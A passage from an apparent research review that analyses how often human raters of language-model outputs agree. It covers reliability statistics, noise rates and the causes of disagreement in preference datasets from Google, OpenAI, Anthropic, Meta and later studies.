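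By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of five ratings would have a reliability of about 0.78 for sensibleness and 0.68 for specificity. But LaMDA's labels were majority votes, which discard the size of the majority. The effect on reliability depends on how evenly raters split on each response. Suppose 80 percent of raters would say yes to half the responses, and 20 percent would say yes to the other half. The majority vote of five then has a reliability of 0.78, slightly above the 0.74 of the average. If many responses are close to an even split, the majority vote is less reliable than the average. Fitting a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions, to Google's figures gives majority-vote reliabilities of about 0.64 for sensibleness and 0.53 for specificity. The choice of curve is an assumption, and confirming it would require the full vote counts.

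Bae, Kwak and colleagues (2022), in *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models*, asked the same two questions about a Korean chatbot designed to phone older people who live alone. Five raters again judged each response. Their raw agreement on sensibleness was 85.2 percent, nine points higher than for Google's Meena, but alpha was almost the same at 0.41. Together, the two statistics imply that raters said yes about 71 percent of the time for Meena and 85 percent for the Korean chatbot. More of the agreement about the Korean chatbot was therefore due to chance, and its raters were no more consistent about which responses failed.

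The Korean figures for specificity, a raw agreement of 66.5 percent and an alpha of 0.45, are inconsistent. On a yes-or-no question, the disagreement expected by chance is at most 50 percent, so with a raw agreement of 66.5 percent, alpha can be at most 0.33. Either the two figures are based on different ways of counting agreement or one of them is wrong.

Some votes in the same study were narrow. In one conversation, a user says that everything is fine, and the chatbot answers that this is good and asks whether the user ate well. All five raters called the answer sensible, and three called it specific. In another, the chatbot signs off with "I'll call you later," which all five called sensible and two called specific. A majority vote labels the first response specific and the second not specific, although the two are similar pleasantries. Bae and colleagues suggest that raters split when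 a response is generic in itself but closely tied to what came before, or the reverse.

### Choosing the best summary

OpenAI's early work on preference labels used summaries and short pieces of fiction rather than conversations. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked raters to pick the most positive of four continuations of a passage from a book, or the best of four summaries of a post on the forum Reddit. Random choices would match 25 percent of the time. Five raters answered 5 percent of the questions, and two of the researchers later answered 100 of these themselves:

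| Who is compared | Most positive continuation | Best summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The paper's main text gives 38 and 46 percent as the agreement between researchers and raters, but a table in its appendix gives them as the agreement between pairs of raters, as above. The appendix is probably right, because it lists margins of error of 2 points for these two figures and 5 points for the others. Five raters form ten pairs on each question and two researchers form only one, so the figures for pairs of raters should have smaller margins.

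On the continuations, raters agreed with researchers slightly more often than with each other. Random error would produce this pattern if the researchers were more careful. On the summaries, raters agreed more with each other than with researchers, which would happen if the raters shared a habit that the researchers lacked. The margins of error are too wide to be sure, but Ziegler and colleagues had other reasons to suspect that some raters mainly checked whether a summary copied the post, because copying is a quick sign of accuracy.

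Even the researchers who wrote the instructions disagreed with each other on nearly four questions in ten. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to trade-offs. Each of the four summaries may have a different fault, so a rater has to decide, for example, whether an omission is worse than a clumsy sentence.

OpenAI supervised its raters much more closely in its next project on summaries, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). It gave them paid training, detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. It kept only raters who worked fast enough and agreed with its researchers often enough, and later fired the weakest. Raters now chose between two summaries, and they agreed with each other 72 percent of the time.

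Raters choosing between two options would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, so a comparison with the earlier project requires kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa between raters rose from 0.28 in the first project to 0.44 in the second, while kappa between researchers hardly changed, going from 0.48 to 0.46. Closer supervision thus brought the raters nearly to the researchers' level, but the researchers still disagreed with each other. After they discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95 percent of the time. Discussion may have exposed mistakes or persuaded people to adopt a colleague's taste. Selecting raters for their agreement with researchers is similarly ambiguous, because it removes both careless people and those with a different idea of a good summary.

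The 77 percent agreement between raters and researchers given in the paper's main text covers only comparisons between summaries from one early model. The estimated agreement for the whole training set is 73 percent. Agreement ranged from about 65 percent, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 percent, for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from a single policy already trained with reinforcement learning. A developer who keeps collecting labels as the policy improves will have more of these comparisons, so an agreement figure from the start of a project can overstate agreement in later data.

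### Helpfulness

To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that followed a wide range of instructions, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for their agreement with researchers on a trial task. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt and agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, which came from the same suppliers but took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. The margins of error, about 1.5 points for each figure, don't easily explain the gap. The result shows that a higher agreement rate need not come from better-vetted raters, but it doesn't show that screening did harm, since the two groups may have compared different responses.

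Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers 63 percent of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with OpenAI's results. The closest OpenAI equivalent is the 73 percent agreement between raters and researchers on summaries, rather than InstructGPT's figure, which measures agreement only among raters. Anthropic's open-ended notion of "helpful" and its decision not to select workers for agreement could each explain some of the gap. Some of the disagreements may also have been the researchers' mistakes, because the crowdworkers had written the requests and knew what they wanted, while the researchers had to guess.

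The figure comes from about 320 comparisons, so its margin of error is nearly 3 points, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unusually difficult. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained only on crowdworkers' choices. This would be expected if part of the disagreement was random error, because a model trained on many people's choices averages out some of that error.

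Meta's 2023 evaluation of its Llama 2 chat models used three raters per comparison and a seven-point helpfulness scale. Meta reported agreement of 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. Raters agreed less when the two models were about equally good than when one was clearly better.

### Datasets since 2024

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, collected four judgments on each of 1,752 pairs of responses for a benchmark of how well models follow instructions. Their 16 raters had degrees and had passed a test on pairs with an obvious winner. They could declare a tie, and did so about 5 percent of the time.

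The published agreement rate of 67.0 percent is how often each rater matched the most common answer among the other three. That answer varies less than one person's vote, so the rate is usually higher than the agreement between two raters. If every pair of responses were equally hard to judge and nobody declared a tie, 67 percent would correspond to about 62 percent agreement between two raters. On this evidence, careful recruitment and more capable models did not produce higher agreement than InstructGPT's raters reached in 2022.

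The agreement rate varied by type of task. It was 74.3 percent for reasoning about numerical data, 73.8 percent for extracting information from a text, 62.6 percent for brainstorming, and 59.5 percent for open questions. On open questions, a rule that always picked the shorter response matched the other raters 61.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than a human rater did.

Expert raters don't necessarily agree with each other more than crowdworkers do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a common eight-factor rubric to score 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. Their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, about as low as those crowdworkers reached when judging conversations about films. The psychiatrists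 disagreed most on suicide and self-harm, where consistent labels matter most.

In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their scores through different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third emphasized cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that neither averaging scores nor adding raters can resolve such differences. The interviews suggest that the disagreement was principled, but the statistics are less clear. On one factor alpha was −0.203, which the researchers interpret as structured disagreement. Alpha can also be negative when raters put the responses in the same order but one scores everything higher than another. Some of the psychiatrists did score consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and correcting for severity would remove that part of the disagreement. Three people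 are also too few to show how opinion divides across a profession.

The table below collects the figures. Its last column gives the published alpha where there is one. For the other raw percentages, it gives kappa, calculated with chance agreement set at 50 percent for two options and 25 percent for four.

| Source | Task | Options | Raters per item | Published statistic | Beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
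| Adiwardana and colleagues | Is the response sensible? | 2 | 5 | 76% raw agreement | 0.42 |
| Adiwardana and colleagues | Is it specific? | 2 | 5 | 66% raw agreement | 0.30 |
| Bae and colleagues | Is the response sensible? | 2 | 5 | 85.2% raw agreement | 0.41 |
| Bae and colleagues | Is it specific? | 2 | 5 | 66.5% raw agreement | 0.45 (at most 0.33 possible) |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Most positive continuation | 4 | 5 on a 5% sample | 38% between raters | 0.17 |
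| Ziegler and colleagues | Best summary | 4 | 5 on a 5% sample | 46% between raters | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better summary | 2 | Usually 1 | 72% between raters | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Better response, from rankings of 4 to 9 | 2 per pair | Usually 1 | 72.6% between training raters | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Same, separate group of raters | 2 per pair | Several on a sample | 77.3% between raters | 0.55 |
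| Bai and colleagues | More helpful or more harmful response | 2 | 1 | 63% between researchers and raters | 0.26 |
| Meta, Llama 2 | More helpful response | 7-point scale | 3 | AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 | Not comparable |
| Lyu and colleagues | Better response | 2, or a tie | 4 | 67.0% between one rater and the other three | Not comparable |
| Jafari and colleagues | Safety and quality of mental health advice | 5-point scale | 3 | Intraclass correlation of 0.087 to 0.295 | Not comparable |

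### From agreement to a noise rate

The noise rate is more useful for training than the agreement rate. Here it means the share of labels that differ from the choice most people in the rater pool would make. It can't be read directly from the agreement rate, because when two raters disagree, one of them still matches the majority view, and two raters who agree may both be in the minority.

Take InstructGPT's 72.6 percent. Suppose first that all comparisons are equally hard, so a rater sides with the majority with the same probability p every time. Two raters agree if they both side with the majority or both go against it:

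p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

The solution is p = 0.836, so about 16 percent of labels go against the majority view.

Suppose instead that raters are unanimous on some comparisons and split evenly on the rest, as if flipping coins. Two raters would disagree half the time on the evenly split comparisons and never on the others, so for overall disagreement to be 27.4 percent, the even splits must make up 54.8 percent of the data. Whichever response a developer treats as correct in an even split, half the labels contradict it, so the overall noise rate is about 27 percent.

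Any other mixture of easy and hard comparisons that gives 72.6 percent agreement has a noise rate between these two extremes. For the 77.3 percent agreement in InstructGPT's second group, the noise rate is between 13 and 23 percent.

If all comparisons are equally hard, most of the rater pool prefers one response in each, and a developer could find out which by adding raters. If the noise instead comes from comparisons that split the pool evenly, more raters wouldn't help, and a good reward model should give the two responses the same score.

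A result from OpenAI's work on summaries helps to choose between two possibilities: that all comparisons are equally hard, or that raters are unanimous on some and effectively flip coins on the rest. On comparisons with enough shared labels, Stiennon and colleagues found that a single rater agreed with researchers 72 percent of the time, while the majority choice of three raters agreed with them 77 percent of the time. If researchers side with the majority as often as raters do, the majority of three should reach 78 percent when comparisons are equally hard. In the coin-flip case, it should stay at 72 percent, since the majority of three coin flips is still a coin flip. The observed 77 percent is much closer to the first prediction and suggests a noise rate nearer the lower limit, which is 17 percent for these data. The evidence is thin, because OpenAI's other agreement figures have margins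 of error of 2 to 4 points and the result comes from summaries rather than conversations.

The noise rate implied by Anthropic's 63 percent agreement between researchers and crowdworkers depends on how much one trusts the researchers. If their choices count as correct, 37 percent of the crowdworkers' labels on those comparisons are noise. If the researchers were no more reliable than the crowdworkers and both groups had the same majority view, the noise rate is between 24.5 and 37 percent.

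A 16 percent noise rate could mean that every rater errs on about one comparison in six, or that the same sixth of raters consistently prefer something else. The raters in the minority may also be right. For example, Anthropic's raters often preferred broken web links, and anyone who rejected them was correct.

### One label per comparison

Most of the preference labels described above have no second label for comparison. Ouyang and colleagues write that most of their comparisons were each labeled by only one contractor because of cost. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more of them. Anthropic's crowdworkers each judged their own conversations.

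When a dataset has only one label per comparison, the labels can't show how often raters would have disagreed. Suppose that in one dataset of 100,000 comparisons, everyone in the rater pool would have made the same choices, while in another of the same size, every choice was a coin flip. Both would record one winner and one loser per comparison, and no calculation on the labels alone could separate real preferences from chance.

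A ranking produces many labels, but they all come from one person. Ranking four responses produces 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. These comparisons can't contradict each other, whereas someone who judged the pairs separately might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which would be a sign of error. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled the comparisons from rankings together as if they were separate data points, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training data that did not carry over to new data.

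A reward model's accuracy provides some indirect evidence of how often raters agree, because no model can predict random labels better than chance. In one experiment, InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 69.6 percent of the choices of raters whose labels were not in their training data. Even a perfect model of the majority view would miss every label that went against it, so probably no more than about 30 percent of those labels did. The actual share could be much lower, since some of the errors may have come from weaknesses in the reward models. Separating the two causes requires labels from more than one rater on the same comparisons.

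Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found that most methodology sections in major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback included no agreement statistics. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each published some figure, but their papers are unusually detailed and so are poor evidence of what is typical. Only OpenAI's figures measure how often the raters who produced training labels agreed with one another. Google's and Meta's come from evaluations of models, and Anthropic's compares raters with researchers.

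Cost is a weak reason not to report the agreement rate. A developer could estimate it by collecting a second label for 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons, which would give a standard error of about 1.4 points if the rate were 73 percent. For a dataset the size of Anthropic's, with about 140,000 comparisons, those extra labels would increase the total by less than 1 percent.

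## Experiments on what makes raters disagree or err

A second label on the same comparison can show that two raters disagree, but not why. They may have read the request differently or wanted different things from an answer, or one may have clicked the wrong button. To narrow down the cause, researchers change the question, the rating options or the raters, then collect new ratings of the same responses. They can also alter the responses and see how the ratings change.

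*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, sorts the causes into the data (such as an ambiguous request), the task (such as an unclear question) and the raters (their tastes, backgrounds and mistakes). It also separates systematic causes from random ones, because a model can only learn to predict the systematic kind. The causes interact. For example, an unclear question leaves more room for personal taste.

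### Changing the question

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev compared these causes in a single experiment. Thirty-three graduate students in computer science judged 720 conversations from Anthropic's preference data, each with two possible responses. Two students judged each conversation, and each student judged the same conversations in two formats. In one, they scored each response alone from 1 to 5. In the other, at a different time and in a new order, they chose the better response or said that neither was better. The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined.

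To compare the formats, the researchers turned each student's two scores into a preference for the higher-scoring response. Two students made the same choice 54 percent of the time with scores and 59 percent of the time with direct comparisons, and kappa was almost the same, at 0.38 and 0.40. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for developers' common assumption that comparisons produce better data. However, taking the difference between one student's scores cancels out how harshly that student scores, just as a direct comparison does, so this test did not measure the main theoretical advantage of comparisons.

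The same student made the same choice in both formats only 60 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. The researchers conclude that the two formats may measure different things. Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the format matters compared with the person. When they pooled the four judgments of each conversation, alpha was 0.40, which is approximately the average over the six possible pairs of judgments. Four of those pairs have known kappas (0.38, 0.40 and 0.50 twice), which leaves about 0.31 for the other two:

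| Judgments compared | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|
| Same student, different formats | 0.50 |
| Different students, same format | 0.38 to 0.40 |
| Different students, different formats | about 0.31 (calculated) |

When two different students rate, agreement is about 0.08 lower if they use different formats than if they use the same one. Across formats, two students agree about 0.19 less than one student does with himself or herself, so personal taste seems to matter more than twice as much as format. Roughly 0.4 remains for slips and other inconsistencies. The students may have remembered some of their earlier answers, which would exaggerate the effect of taste. No student repeated a format, so the experiment can't separate a student's reaction to the new format from ordinary inconsistency.

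Dsouza and Kovatchev also looked for conversations that are ambiguous however the question is asked. Students differed by at least three points on about 10 percent of items in the scoring format and 13 percent in the comparison format. The overlap between these two sets of items was 0.25, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and unrelated sets would score about 0.11. Most wide disagreements therefore didn't recur in the other format, even though the same two people were judging.

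Removing these items raised weighted kappa for the comparisons from 0.43 to 0.72, and the researchers describe the remaining data as high-quality. But deleting the largest disagreements raises agreement automatically. Students' consistency across formats is a better test, and it rose only from 60 to 62 percent on the remaining items.

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues changed what the question covered. Their raters ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For comparison, the researchers also collected labels for responses from the same round of the project with a single question about overall preference:

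| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa, with chance at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more helpful? | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| Which is safer? | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| Which is better overall? | 61.7% | 0.23 |

One of their examples shows why the overall question is harder. A user asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a full, well-organized answer, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. Raters can agree that the first is more helpful and the second is safer, yet disagree about which is better because they weigh the two qualities differently.

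When raters judge helpfulness and harm in separate questions, the developers decide how to trade one off against the other, which is partly why the labels contain less disagreement. Safe RLHF trains the policy to increase predicted helpfulness while keeping average predicted harm below a limit the developers set.

Dai and colleagues also report that in spot checks they approved at least 90 percent of raters' separate labels, but less than 80 percent of their answers to the single question. That contrast is weaker evidence, because the researchers accepted a batch of separate labels only if they agreed with at least 90 percent of a sample. Preparation may also have contributed to the higher agreement. The researchers had found that crowdworkers could struggle with the artificial separation of the two qualities, so they wrote guides with examples. They also tested about 200 candidates and kept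 only 70.

### Checking old labels with reward models

Asking people to re-rate a whole dataset is expensive. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, instead used eight independently trained reward models as a second opinion on Anthropic's preference data. All eight were among the best performers on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. For each comparison, the researchers counted how many of the models gave a higher score to the response that the crowdworker had chosen:

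| Models that agree with the crowdworker | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

In 25.8 percent of comparisons, fewer than half the models support the crowdworker's choice. Yeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the data is highly unreliable, but the figure is not an error rate, because the models can also disagree with each other, as in a five-to-three vote.

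A unanimous vote against a label is more informative. If each model independently had a 30 percent chance of being wrong, all eight would reject a correct label less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The 7.1 percent of labels that no model supports must therefore include many wrong ones, or many cases in which the models make the same error. The votes alone can't show which explanation is right, because reward models learn from preference data and may share a bias towards long or confident answers. The votes also can't reveal a bias that the models share with the crowdworkers, such as favouring answers with plausible but broken links.

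Yeh and colleagues had three people re-label 160 comparisons, 40 from each level of agreement. These annotators could answer "both are good" or "both are bad," and they explained their choices. Of the labels that no model supported and most annotators also rejected, 64 percent were plain mistakes. In one comparison where all eight models rejected the crowdworker's label, a user asks what to buy their dog for Christmas. The crowdworker had preferred a response that suggests asking the dog over one that recommends a bed and toys.

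Even if 64 percent of all the labels with no support were plain mistakes, they would make up only about 4.6 percent of the dataset. The labels with partial support probably include additional mistakes, and an estimate from 40 comparisons is imprecise. But most of the 25.8 percent may have other causes.

The annotators' notes suggest some reasons they disagreed with each other. Only 2 percent of the disagreements came from plain mistakes. In 37 percent, the annotators saw the same faults but disagreed about how serious they were. In 29 percent, they valued different things, such as a direct answer or a follow-up question, and in 28 percent the answer depended on the user's tastes, as with travel recommendations.

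Other comparisons had no good response to choose, especially in the harmlessness data, where both responses were often harmful, false or irrelevant. A crowdworker who has to pick one may choose at random or because of a trivial detail. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" option. When Dsouza and Kovatchev's students could choose neither response, they did so 20 percent of the time.

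Yeh and colleagues then reversed the labels that no model supported, removed many of the comparisons in which both responses were likely to be bad, and trained a model on the cleaned data. GPT-4o judged its answers to be at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data for 77 of 100 prompts. The cleaned data may well be better, but GPT-4o could also favor the same kinds of answers as the committee, so the test is not an independent check.

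### Ten reasons for disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used existing datasets with several human labels per comparison. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers set aside comparisons in which every rater was indifferent or had only a slight preference. Raters favoured opposite responses in 39 percent of all MultiPref comparisons and 24 percent of all HelpSteer2 comparisons.

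The researchers read samples of these disputed comparisons and sorted the apparent reasons into four groups. One comparison could have several reasons:

| Group | Reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | More than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
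| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response that are hard to spot or weigh | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. They can't establish this from the table, because it has no category for raters' mistakes, and "Errors" refers to errors in the responses. If a rater clicked at random, the researchers could still attribute the disagreement to length or format, since most pairs of responses differ in both. They sorted only disputed comparisons, so they can't show that differences in length are more common in those than in comparisons where all raters agreed. Three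 of the researchers also sorted 100 examples independently, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6.

The large number of disputed comparisons also doesn't show whether raters have different tastes or make errors. Suppose four raters share the same preference but each goes against it 16 percent of the time, the lower estimate for InstructGPT's labels. At least one would still dissent in about half of all comparisons.

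The same paper has better evidence of systematic disagreement. In 11 percent of MultiPref comparisons and 15 percent of those in HelpSteer2, raters strongly preferred opposite responses, which is harder to explain as raters wavering between similar answers. To test whether a model could predict these divided comparisons from the text, the researchers trained a reward model to predict both the average rating and how widely opinions would vary. Given one strongly divided comparison and one with high agreement, it identified the divided one 62 percent of the time on MultiPref and 58 percent on HelpSteer2. Another design reached 65 percent on HelpSteer2. Guessing would give 50 percent.

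Predictions of disagreement from the text were only modestly better than chance, but purely random slips would not be predictable, so some of the disagreement is probably systematic. Slips could also be more common with difficult texts, though, which would make disagreement partly predictable too.

Standard reward models did slightly worse than guessing on this test. They often scored one response well above the other when raters were split, with gaps about as large as when raters largely agreed. This happened even when the models were trained on every rater's label instead of the majority vote.

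### Whether experts settle the question

Experts should make fewer careless mistakes than crowdworkers, so their disagreements might be better evidence of different ideas of a good answer. The three psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues also spent 90 minutes together before rating, discussing the scales and practising on examples, but their ratings still had low reliability.

Reliability was lowest for "boundaries," which covers how clearly a response conveys the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5. In an interview, Expert C said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

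Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that further discussion could not resolve unless one psychiatrist gave up a defensible position. But part of the disagreement may come from the question itself. The psychiatrists would probably agree on whether a response states that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. Asking about each feature separately, as Dai and colleagues did with helpfulness and safety, would leave only the disagreement about how much each feature should count.

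Expert C gave a 2 to 92 percent of all responses, which also makes low reliability unavoidable on this factor. Scores that barely vary provide little information about which responses are better, and correcting for the rater's severity can't restore it. The researchers stress that Expert C gave a 2 in 96 percent of the cases where Expert A gave a 4, but this adds little because it is close to Expert C's overall rate.

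Three coherent outlooks appear in the interviews, focused on safety, engagement and culture, but the ratings support this less clearly. Jafari and colleagues write that Expert C saw the responses as the least adequate and the most harmful, citing average harm ratings of 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5. Yet their methods section defines 5 as the best score on every factor. If that is correct, Expert C considered the responses safer than the other psychiatrists did. This reading seems more likely, because otherwise a psychiatrist judged typical answers from leading models to be almost as harmful as possible.

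Disagreement was only slightly greater where the stakes were higher. Ratings of responses about suicide differed from the psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.60 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The difference is statistically significant.

The researchers call their result an existence proof, and three raters are enough to show that expertise and a shared rubric don't guarantee agreement. Three aren't enough to show that clinical outlook caused the disagreement, because only one person represented each outlook. Expert A's scores may reflect a safety-first philosophy or just personal habits. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the researchers couldn't measure how consistent each psychiatrist was. The interviews also came after the ratings, and people may give clearer reasons for their choices afterward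 than they had at the time. Jafari and colleagues recommend that future raters declare their outlook before they start. With several psychiatrists for each outlook and some repeated ratings, researchers could test directly whether outlook causes the disagreement.

### Features that mislead raters together

Studies of disagreement can't detect a mistake that every rater makes. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for language models, warns that common reasoning biases can mislead all or most raters. Vague instructions can also produce what looks like a shared bias, if they lead raters to judge something slightly different from what was intended. To look for such errors, researchers can change a feature that should not affect a judgment and check whether the ratings change.

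Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of language models' responses. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if they were authorities. Other hidden instructions asked for simple or complex language. The models produced 1,500 responses, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers rated the responses' overall quality, another marked specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex the responses were. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

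Crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found, and they missed more of them in assertive responses. A cautious tone led crowdworkers to report more factual errors than they did in responses generated without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers' expectations might explain that reversal, since the researchers had written the tone instructions and could probably recognize the results. A general difference in strictness between them and the crowdworkers would not explain it. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality, but this could mean that good answers sound assertive, that assertive answers seem good, or both.

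In another test, the researchers showed crowdworkers some responses alongside the wrong request. More than 97 percent of the time, crowdworkers correctly rated the mismatched response lower than the one next to it. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in mismatched responses, even though changing the request can't make a statement false and the instructions had told them to judge facts independently of the request. This is experimental evidence of a halo effect, and is more convincing than correlations between scores because the researchers changed only the relevance of the response.

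Crowdworkers who rated overall quality also gave factual errors little weight. A refusal to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects. Training a policy on such scores would reward answering much more strongly than accuracy.

Information from outside a response can also affect ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues had 162 people use one of six GPT or Claude models to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, a third of them read an accurate description of their model, a third read that they had a stronger model than they did, and a third read that they had a weaker one.

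Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. After the three tasks, the gap was smaller but still present. The quality of the work depended on the model's real capability, and the description had no significant effect on it.

Changes in people's ratings were closely related to whether the model had met their expectations, but not to the measured quality of their work. Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings, including the preference data behind public leaderboards, measure expectations at least as much as the model. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with human raters' scores. Such a noisy measure could hide a real relationship between quality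 and ratings. The participants also rated a single model as a whole, whereas preference labelers usually choose between two responses.

Developers can keep this bias out of preference labels by hiding the model's name from raters, as Jafari and colleagues did with their psychiatrists, but this is hard to do for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks because users know which product they are using.

### What clearer instructions can change

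Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that the right response to disagreement depends on the task. Some questions have a single observable answer, such as how many times a name appears in a document, so any disagreement means someone made a mistake. Others, such as whether a text is sexist, depend on people's beliefs and experiences, so reasonable people will disagree. Rating helpfulness involves both kinds of question, such as whether a piece of code runs and whether an explanation is too long for the reader.

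Clearer instructions help most when raters disagree because they are answering different questions. Developers can ask about conflicting qualities separately, define terms such as "boundaries," and let raters say that both responses are bad. The gains can be worthwhile but limited. In the Safe RLHF experiment, most of the disagreement remained after the questions were separated. When a user's request is ambiguous, raters can't learn from instructions what the user meant.

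To reduce slips caused by confusion and fatigue, Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds and short tasks. Averaging several ratings reduces the effect of the slips that remain. Errors that raters share are harder to remove. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors when a response's tone was assertive, even though they were asked directly whether it contained any. Raters may need time and tools to check the facts, as well as an instruction to look for mistakes.

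When raters disagree about length, format, technical level or acceptable risk, they mostly have different opinions about what makes a good answer. A developer can write a rule that shorter answers are better, and raters who follow it will agree more often, but their labels will reflect the developer's taste instead of their own. Kraus and Kroll give the example of researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who focused so closely on agreement when they classified television violence that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

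## Whether raters agree with themselves over time

When two raters disagree, asking each one again helps distinguish a difference in taste from a mistake. In a test-retest design, a rater judges the same items twice, with enough time or other work in between that the earlier answers are hard to remember. Raters should repeat answers that reflect a stable taste, but they will often change answers that came from a mistake or a passing mood.

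A rater's self-consistency also limits how far that rater can agree with anyone else. Suppose Ana prefers response A to response B but sometimes hurries and picks B by mistake, so she picks A only 80 percent of the time. Two of her judgments match 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A colleague who shares her preference and makes mistakes as often also matches her 68 percent of the time, and one who shares it but never makes mistakes matches her 80 percent of the time. Both figures would be lower if their preferences differed.

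If raters' errors are independent, the correlation between two raters' numerical scores can't exceed the square root of the product of their test-retest correlations. If one rater's scores correlate at 0.5 across occasions and another's at 0.8, the correlation between the two raters can be no more than 0.63. People who remember their earlier answers will seem more consistent than they are, so the calculated limit may be too high.

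### Choosing again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether raters repeat their preference judgments. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of responses to requests from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68 percent of the time.

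Participants had also marked how strongly they preferred a response. They repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (74 percent) and 17 of 29 slight ones (59 percent). This 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unstable and tested their models only on the strong ones. Anthropic similarly dropped choices at the weakest setting.

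The 68 percent figure probably understates how stable the choices were. Participants could answer "about the same", as they did in 18 percent of the main judgments, and switching from a preference to that answer counted as inconsistent. The paper doesn't separate these switches from reversals of preference. However, the researchers had selected pairs of responses that differed greatly, which should have made the choices easier than usual.

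The study's reward model predicted 72.8 percent of strong preferences, almost the same rate at which people repeated them. If people reversed every preference they did not repeat, a model that perfectly predicted people's usual choices would score between 74 and 85 percent. The lower figure would apply if people were certain about some comparisons and chose at random on the rest, and the higher if all comparisons were equally hard. Some of the reward model's apparent errors may therefore be choices that the same people would not have made again.

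### Near-repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms

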